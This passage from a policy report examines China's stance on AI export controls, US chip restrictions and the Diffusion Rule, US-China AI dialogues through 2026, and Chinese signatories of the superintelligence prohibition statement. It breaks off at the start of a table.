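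Support has grown with each vote. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53 on 24 December 2021, by 94 to 53 on 7 December 2022 and by 105 to 53 on 2 December 2024. Some reports from 2021 give 75 to 55, which was the vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. Fifteen states that had not supported the 2022 text voted for the 2024 one. Brazil moved from abstention to support near the end of its term as chair of both the NSG and the missile regime, but Argentina moved from abstention to opposition. India, which Beijing keeps out of the NSG, has abstained.

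The 2024 text criticized restrictions more harshly than the 2022 one but asked less of export control arrangements. It described the restrictions as "increasing" and added a reference to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". The First Committee voted separately on one paragraph, probably the one with this new language, and kept it by 87 votes to 53 with 22 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2024). In 2022 the Assembly had said that control arrangements should be "open to participation by all States", but in 2024 it asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". China gave up a demand for equal membership and won a larger majority for its complaint about sanctions, which suggests that the complaint mattered more to it.

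Western governments object that the resolution treats export controls as unjust. They argue that common lists and standards help every country trade in sensitive goods, because suppliers sell more readily to buyers whose controls they trust. Some cite studies that associate export controls with more high-technology trade, although richer countries tend to have more of both. Western governments also suspect that China is using developing countries' grievances to attack restrictions aimed at itself. SIPRI's account supports part of each side's case: the resolutions draw on real and long-standing resentment, but sanctions often obstruct transfers more than the clubs do, and China and the other supporters still work in the NSG as before.

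The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024) responds to two American claims, that US controls affect less than one per cent of world trade and that Washington refuses only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replied that this one per cent contains the most advanced equipment, and that most of the refused applications came from developing countries, which the refusals keep at the bottom of the international division of labour. The first reply is a good one because share of trade value is a poor measure of the importance of a few thousand chips. The ministry gave no figures for the second.

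In the same paper, China accepts that states have a sovereign right to control dual-use goods "as necessary". The dispute is therefore over which controls are "undue", a term the resolution does not define. The 2024 text mentions "guiding principles" as a possible next step, and these might define it.

The Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time in December 2026. When its First Committee approved the text at the end of October, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said it urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to the business news service Yicai. After the final vote, her colleague Guo Jiakun tied the resolution to AI, saying that AI and other new technologies were developing fast while the gap between North and South kept widening. He condemned those who abuse export controls to build a "technology iron curtain". Xinhua quoted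 him as saying that the resolution had again passed with a high vote, but he gave no figures.

These votes give Beijing evidence that other states share its complaint. They also show the limits of the forum it prefers, because the states that voted against make most of the restricted equipment and can ignore the result. The United States and the European Union likewise objected to a draft on AI governance that another Assembly committee approved on 25 November 2026. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That majority falls far short of the broad consensus that China says AI rules should rest on.

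### American chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. These rules covered a whole country's access to a general-purpose technology, whereas earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military users.

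The first version restricted only chips that were both fast at calculation and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed down the data links and sold China the result as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for data links and set limits on computing performance, which covered both products. It also applied the controls to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run large models.

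Each revision of the chip rules gave Chinese officials a reason to think that the limits would change whenever Chinese companies adapted to them. A treaty that defined its tiers by computing power would raise the same suspicion, particularly if American officials could revise the threshold.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: three tiers of countries

The Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The framework is the closest any government has come to writing down a tiered system for AI. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions and limits based on where the buyer was headquartered and where the chips would go.

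| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited for companies based there |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Poland, Israel and Saudi Arabia | Licences, with a cap for each country |
| Third | China, Russia and about 20 others under US arms embargoes | A presumption that Washington would refuse |

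The standard cap for a second-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" over the three years from 2025 to 2027. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them, fewer than a single large American data centre could hold.

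There were several ways around the cap:

- A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's total.
- A company that met American security standards could become a "national validated end user" and acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.
- A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and technology could double its country's cap.
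- A large cloud company from the first tier could build abroad under a general authorisation, if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.

If Brazil wanted a national computing centre with 200,000 H100s, it could not build one under the standard cap, even after doubling the cap. It could build one through a Brazilian company that Washington had approved, or rent capacity from an American cloud company. Either way, the United States would set the conditions. The NPT also puts conditions on its lower tier, but the states in that tier agreed to them, whereas Washington imposed the Diffusion Rule by regulation.

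The department also controlled exports of model weights, a model's trained parameters, for the first time. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few if any had then reached. Exporters would need a licence to send such weights outside the first tier, and applications for the third tier would face a presumption of denial. In some cases the requirement also applied to models that foreign companies had trained on American chips. The rule exempted weights published for anyone to download, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. A Chinese laboratory that released a strong open-weight model would therefore have raised the threshold for the American controls.

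China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the rule the day it was announced. It called the rule another case of stretching national security and abusing export controls, said it broke international trade rules, and accused Washington of interfering in third countries' trade. The last charge had some merit, because the rule changed little for China, which already could not buy the best chips, and mostly affected countries that had no dispute with the United States. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier, and the European Commission also complained. None of WAICO's first 37 members would have been in the first tier.

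The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". American officials thus accepted much of the argument against ranking countries, at least friendly ones.

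China got no relief, and on the same day the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" risked breaking American export rules. The department soon softened the wording, but China's Commerce Ministry called the policy unilateral bullying and threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry it out.

### From tiers to partners: chips and Pax Silica in 2026

Washington has since relied less on formal tiers and more on deals. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case, provided that American buyers had enough chips, an independent US laboratory had tested the shipment, and China received no more than half the volume sold in the United States. Nvidia's newer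 Blackwell chips remained off limits.

The opening has had little effect. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, and Beijing has held up a large consignment. Beijing's reluctance to take the chips complicates its complaint about a blockade, because a government that wanted access above all would have let them in. It seems to fear depending on a supply that Washington could cut off at any time, which is reasonable given the policy changes since 2022.

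For allies, the successor to the first tier is Pax Silica, a partnership the United States launched in December 2025. It covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel were the first to sign its non-binding declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The State Department said the partnership aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", a clear reference to China's hold on critical minerals, and to help "aligned nations" develop AI.

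Pax Silica sets no chip quotas, and its members include Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the Emirates and India, all of which the Diffusion Rule had placed in its second tier. A country can now improve its position by joining a partnership, which is less embarrassing than appealing against a rank. China probably sees little difference, since a group of "aligned nations" is close to what it meant in 2023 when it condemned exclusive groups and ideological lines in AI.

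The United States did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but American companies impose their own limits. OpenAI has blocked API access from China since July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies, even those operating outside China. Chinese companies publish strong models that Americans can download, so China's usual complaint about a blockade has some basis for model weights.

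### The military case for the controls

The American government says its export controls address a military threat. When the Commerce Department introduced them in 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to monitor its own citizens. The same processor can train a translation model or help simulate a warhead, and American officials cannot check how it is used once it is in China.

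China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which its armed forces are meant to benefit from advances in civilian industry, strengthens this case. If civilian laboratories share their work with the military, a promise that a chip is for civilian use gives little assurance. SIPRI explains that, on this reasoning, the United States has to treat every export to China as a possible transfer to China's defence industry. Beijing's resolutions affirm a right to peaceful use but include no way for a supplier to confirm that the use is peaceful.

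But American officials have also described the aim as staying ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Washington has also allowed sales of the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered the chip a serious military danger.

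Both motives are real, and they are hard to separate in AI because a general lead in the technology is also a military advantage. From an American point of view, that is a good argument for the controls, but trying to preserve such a lead is also close to what Beijing means by containment.

### China's own export controls

China has built much the same kind of export control system. Its Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, lets the government restrict goods, services and technology to protect national security and retaliate against countries that abuse export controls against China. China's main leverage comes from minerals. It refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some chips.

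Beijing began to require licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, the day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. This rule was formally equal because it applied to buyers in every country, but it also hurt countries that had not imposed the tariffs. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and India had to halt some production when the magnets ran short.

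China went furthest on 9 October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for making the most advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. Washington has long claimed a similar power over foreign goods made with American technology, a practice Beijing condemns as "long-arm jurisdiction". China suspended the measures in November under a trade truce with the United States.

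Beijing also aims export controls at individual countries. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, it banned the export of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes and warned that it would hold anyone in a third country liable for passing such goods on. It has also begun to guard AI technology, and that same month the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese engineers, complied with China's rules on exporting technology.

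Chinese officials reply that their controls are lawful, that they grant licences for civilian use, and that Washington started it. In several cases Washington did act first, and a state under pressure may retaliate with a tool it would prefer nobody to have. But China imposed the ban on Japan in response to a political statement about Taiwan, not a Japanese export control of comparable breadth, and the October rules would have applied to companies worldwide. China's conduct as a supplier fits the explanation from position, in which Beijing objects to controls mainly when others hold them. It is hard to reconcile with a principle that nobody may use technology to hold others back.

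### How a tiered treaty would look from Beijing

If a tiered AI treaty put China in the lower tier, Chinese officials could largely repeat objections they have already made. In 2025 they told the UN that AI must not become an instrument of hegemony, and in December 2026 they condemned a technology iron curtain. They could also point out that the treaty's list of forbidden countries resembled the one in the Diffusion Rule, and that Washington itself had considered second-tier status too insulting for friendly countries.

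China could accept a tiered system that placed it in the upper tier, as it did with the NSG, which admitted it. It might then oppose new entrants as firmly as it has opposed India's entry to the NSG. But it might remain suspicious, and would still want to know whether the other upper-tier members would sell it chips. If they kept refusing, China would have the same legal rank as the United States but much less ability to use it.

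Access to chips is therefore the most obvious thing to offer China, under an equal ban as well as a tiered treaty. A clause on peaceful AI, modelled on the NPT's clause on peaceful nuclear energy, would give Beijing a legal claim to that access, which its resolutions have never secured. But the chips that run permitted AI can also train prohibited AI, whereas nuclear suppliers can sell a reactor and withhold the enrichment plant. Before agreeing to sales, American officials would want a way to check how the chips were used, which would mean inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

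## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

China also talks directly with the United States about AI, as one of two leading powers rather than one of 193 UN members. The two governments have discussed it at five main meetings since May 2024. Each publishes its own account afterwards, and American officials have announced some agreements that the Chinese accounts leave out.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | From one side only |
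|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A discussion of AI risks | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI, which officials confirmed orally | US: the aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
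| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | US: an agreement to call AI "super intelligence". China: an agreement to prevent misuse jointly |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human control, in different terms | US: an agreement on the human role in military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold the first US-China meeting on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Afterwards, American officials said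 they had raised China's misuse of AI. Chinese officials said they had protested against American restrictions and argued for the UN as the main channel for AI rules.

The Lima meeting produced the firmest text of the talks. Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their written accounts. It is a very small rule that applies equally to both countries. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each already favoured.

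The Lima statement also leaves much unrestricted. For example, an AI system could warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as the president gives the order. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests bringing Britain, France and Russia into the Lima understanding and then taking it to the UN, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. China's acceptance of the statement fits the explanation from need, because Beijing gave up nothing that it wanted to keep.

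### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the gap, although the documents the two sides published at the time did not show this. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the main talks, covered trade, Taiwan and Ukraine but not AI. The next day, Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered seven questions without mentioning AI, according to the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm sales, but also omitted AI.

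After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. Asked about this on 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between governments, but he did not repeat Bessent's aim of keeping the models from nonstate actors. He called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

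Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the summit as a whole "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. The same was true of AI, where Bessent described a specific task and Guo described a relationship between equals.

### Non-proliferation with China on the permitted side

Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. This is a form of non-proliferation, but it differs from the NPT because he named no state that would have to go without the models. Suppose Brazil's government trained a model that matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. A tiered treaty that put Brazil in the lower tier would forbid the model. Under a rule about non-state actors, Brazil could keep it if it guarded it properly, and the United States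 and China would have the same duty to guard theirs.

Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a close legal precedent. It obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. China voted for it, so Beijing has already accepted a binding rule of this kind. China's 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* also calls for cooperation against terrorists and organised criminals who misuse AI.

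Chinese officials have answered Bessent in broader language. Before the summit, Ambassador Xie Feng proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off. In September Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Wang's wording concerns how people use AI, whereas Bessent spoke about who may have a model. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download therefore defeats Bessent's purpose, though it may do nothing wrong by Wang's standard.

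Chinese scholars had discussed the idea before Bessent raised it, and they mostly liked it. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposed that the two countries adopt common safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, share information about people who attempt it, and open a hotline. Two Chinese participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue replied in the same Brookings Institution collection. Qi Haotian wrote that preventing such harm was "not a concession to geopolitical rivals" but a shared security interest. Zheng Lefeng openly called the task non-proliferation and thought it easier than most other security cooperation, because it would aim to stop third parties rather than hold back either country's AI.

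Both attached conditions. Qi opposed "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which could widen the technology gap between countries, and said cooperation should help developing countries build capacity. Zheng wanted to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and to extend any bilateral understanding through the UN. Zheng also doubted that the nuclear methods would work for AI. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by controlling scarce materials, while anyone can copy AI cheaply, and a malicious group can choose the least regulated system.

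Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing during the May summit, was warier of American intentions. She argued that China would exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents but would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

Her concern is well founded, because a rule against non-state actors could easily become a barrier between states. Almost every leading AI developer is a private company, and therefore a non-state actor. Somebody would have to decide which companies may hold dangerous models, and a start-up in São Paulo might not be approved. Open-weight models are a harder problem, because a developer cannot let a Kenyan university download a model and be sure that a criminal gang won't. Keeping the most capable models from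 gangs would therefore require Chinese companies to stop publishing them. Developing countries would then lose their cheapest access to advanced AI, even though the rule did not mention them.

China would also lose one of its main ways of competing if it restricted open models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press Beijing on them in these talks, since Beijing would see the pressure as a disguised attempt to hold Chinese AI back. Bessent gave Beijing reason for that view in November, when he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

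Bessent's aim would let China keep the powerful models it builds but would not entitle it to use American ones. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 organisations in 15 countries so they could repair their software, but none was Chinese, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users.

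### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they began after four months, in New York, a few days before Xi arrived in the United States. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng there and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). It was the first under the May agreement, but the two countries had also held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, so the officials who negotiate tariffs also discussed AI safety.

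The presidents then described their positions very differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of their private talks, in which Trump sounds much more like Xi and says that AI "concerns the future of humanity". The White House had not published an account by the next morning, so the Chinese account is the only source for Trump's private remarks.

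Xi was asking for cooperation on risks, contrary to Trump's suggestion that Beijing wanted nothing new. Trump was right only in that neither government proposed a limit on what its companies could build.

Both sides then published lists of results, which nearly match on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things in its fact sheet, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This is the most substantial AI agreement the two governments have both put in writing. It commits them to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree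 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

The first item on the American list is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Whether or not Xi agreed to the new term, his government has not adopted it. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout its list, and Chinese state media still used "AI" for the Shenzhen meeting in November.

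The American name suggests a much more ambitious negotiation than the one taking place. The White House uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so an "SI incident" could be a current model breaking into a power company's network. Neither list mentions superintelligence in the narrower sense or a ban on it. An American official who later heard a proposal to "prohibit superintelligence" might also take it as a proposal to prohibit the whole AI industry.

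Wang Yi invoked sovereign equality in his account of the visit. The presidents had agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Wang as explaining that reciprocity meant the two countries were "equal in sovereignty" and neither stood above the other. Wang was claiming parity with the United States, whereas Ma Zhaoxu had used sovereign equality at the UN a year earlier to argue that wealthy nations must not monopolise AI governance. Both uses are consistent with the UN Charter, but only Ma's served the interests of countries like Zambia.

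### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. On 10 November, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

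Bessent announced the main result on television the day after the meeting. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that destroyed a single truck without human approval would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major operations. China's very narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban is compatible with the narrower rule but hard to reconcile with the broader one.

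The Chinese account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination against AI safety risks so that the technology "always remains under human control", but he does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. The presidents may well have agreed on something, since the Lima statement had covered similar ground. But until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding, it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima statement.

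Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

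### Hopeful and sceptical readings

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) makes a good case for modest talks. He thinks binding agreements are probably not achievable for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to a rival. American officials would not have to trust their Chinese counterparts, because they could soon tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk. They might also learn something, since China already requires companies to register and test many models.

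Some Chinese commentators have similar hopes. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) for practical cooperation alongside competition, and in May she called a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a spiral in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs more restrictions. On this view, regular talks could keep the spiral from getting out of control.

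Others in China suspect the talks are a trap. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected the United States to tighten its controls despite the talks, and it did so in November.

American sceptics worry that Beijing wants the dialogue mainly as a place to bargain over chips. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September. Sheehan favours talks but says Washington should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips. Putting trade negotiators in charge makes such a bargain more likely. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and produce agreements that would constrain China's AI development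 to some degree and America's modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the talks should not aim at a treaty or even at shared norms.

The results so far justify modest expectations. In two and a half years the two governments have produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, a forum, and a warning channel with no published rules. Even so, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* cites analysts who valued the September summit for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. A channel that officials have tested on small incidents would be useful in a large one, and any stricter agreement would need a similar channel.

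### Two powers and the Global South

The talks fit poorly with China's claim that AI rules should be made at the UN and that developing countries must help write them. China made the UN argument to the Americans in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026, its published list of results did not mention the UN or developing countries in connection with AI, and neither did Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese officials still make those arguments elsewhere, but they seem to press them less when Washington offers to recognize China as an equal. This supports the explanation from position, though a short list of summit results is weak evidence of doctrine.

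Chinese experts disagree about how much of AI governance China and the United States should decide between themselves. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, argued in May that only these two countries had the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards effective AI governance. Cai argued the next day that governance could not be limited to a few technological powers and had to include the Global South. Zheng and Sun would reconcile these positions by having the two countries reach understandings first and then take them to the UN.

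Beijing has mostly kept the two tracks apart, discussing risks and incidents with Washington and offering training and technology to developing countries through WAICO. Guo linked the tracks only loosely when he said that Chinese-American cooperation would serve "the common welfare of the international community". This has worked so far because the bilateral agreements place no duties on other countries, and a country like Kenya loses nothing if Washington warns Beijing about a malfunctioning model.

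China's partners are already wary of restrictions on their access to AI. During Xi's visit to the United States, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The warning was obviously aimed at American chip policy, but it would apply equally to a Chinese-American agreement to stop publishing the most capable models.

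Washington wants to keep the tracks separate for a different reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If American officials hold to that position, Beijing could not follow Zheng's and Sun's advice without risking the dialogue. Even if Washington relented, the two powers would be asking the General Assembly to approve a text they had already agreed between themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union did that with the NPT in 1968, and the People's Daily called the result a fraud.

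## Chinese scientists who signed calls to prohibit superintelligence

Neither government has used the talks to propose a limit on how capable AI may become, but several prominent people in Chinese AI have publicly asked for one. In October 2025 they signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Most of them hold posts in state institutions and some advise officials, but their signatures may not indicate what Beijing would accept.

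### One sentence and two conditions

The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists reached a broad consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The statement names no country and makes no exceptions, so it describes an equal ban. But it leaves open questions a treaty would have to settle, including who would enforce the ban and who would decide when to lift it. It doesn't say whether there would be a consensus if Chinese researchers judged a design safe and American researchers did not. The second condition is even harder to apply, because the statement doesn't specify whose public has to agree. China's government would presumably claim to speak for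 its own citizens and would not want American opinion polls to determine what Chinese laboratories may build.

Signing also commits a person to rather little. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, interpreted the statement as leaving ordinary AI alone, and said critics who think superintelligence is years away should expect the ban to change very little in the meantime (thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

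Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any workable prohibition would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which nobody would be happy to endorse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had been right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of an open letter, but Beijing would raise an objection close to Ball's, given how it has bargained over inspections. A Chinese scientist can sign the letter without taking a position on that objection.

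### The Chinese signatories

The Future of Life Institute organised the call, and its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, names two signatories from China, Andrew Yao and Zhang Peng (listed as Peng Zhang). The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin.

Yao is the most eminent of them. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, while at Princeton. He moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004 and later gave up his American citizenship to become a Chinese citizen. He is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In June 2024 Xi Jinping wrote to him to praise his work since his return, an honour few scientists receive.

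Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Both men work for a state university, but neither is a government official.

Zhang Peng's signature is surprising because he runs a leading AI company, Zhipu. Known abroad as Z.ai, Zhipu makes the GLM models and has investment from several local governments in China. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, checked eight large developers in November 2025. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. Zhang was the only chief executive of the eight who had signed.

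It may have been easy for him to sign because he saw superintelligence as vague and distant. Three weeks before the statement came out, he said that the idea was too vague for a timeline and that by 2030 AI would probably surpass people only in some respects, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. A year later Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", as the AI safety researcher Jacques Thibodeau, posting as jacquesthibs (2026), noted in *Trump on superintelligence*. That would bring the company closer to recursive self-improvement, and so perhaps to superintelligence.

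Reports often add a fourth name, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also heads the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. His signature is plausible, since he has warned about superintelligence more often than any of the others, but it is unconfirmed. The organiser's newsletter doesn't list him, and a state newspaper that interviewed him about the letter did not say he had signed it.

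No serving Chinese official is known to have signed. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories either. The absence of Alibaba's chief executive is unsurprising, since he had declared superintelligence the company's goal only a month earlier.

### What they signed before and since

The same people have signed other statements on AI risk, most of them through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started these meetings in 2023, and each has ended with a joint statement by Chinese and Western participants.

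| Statement | Main request | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|
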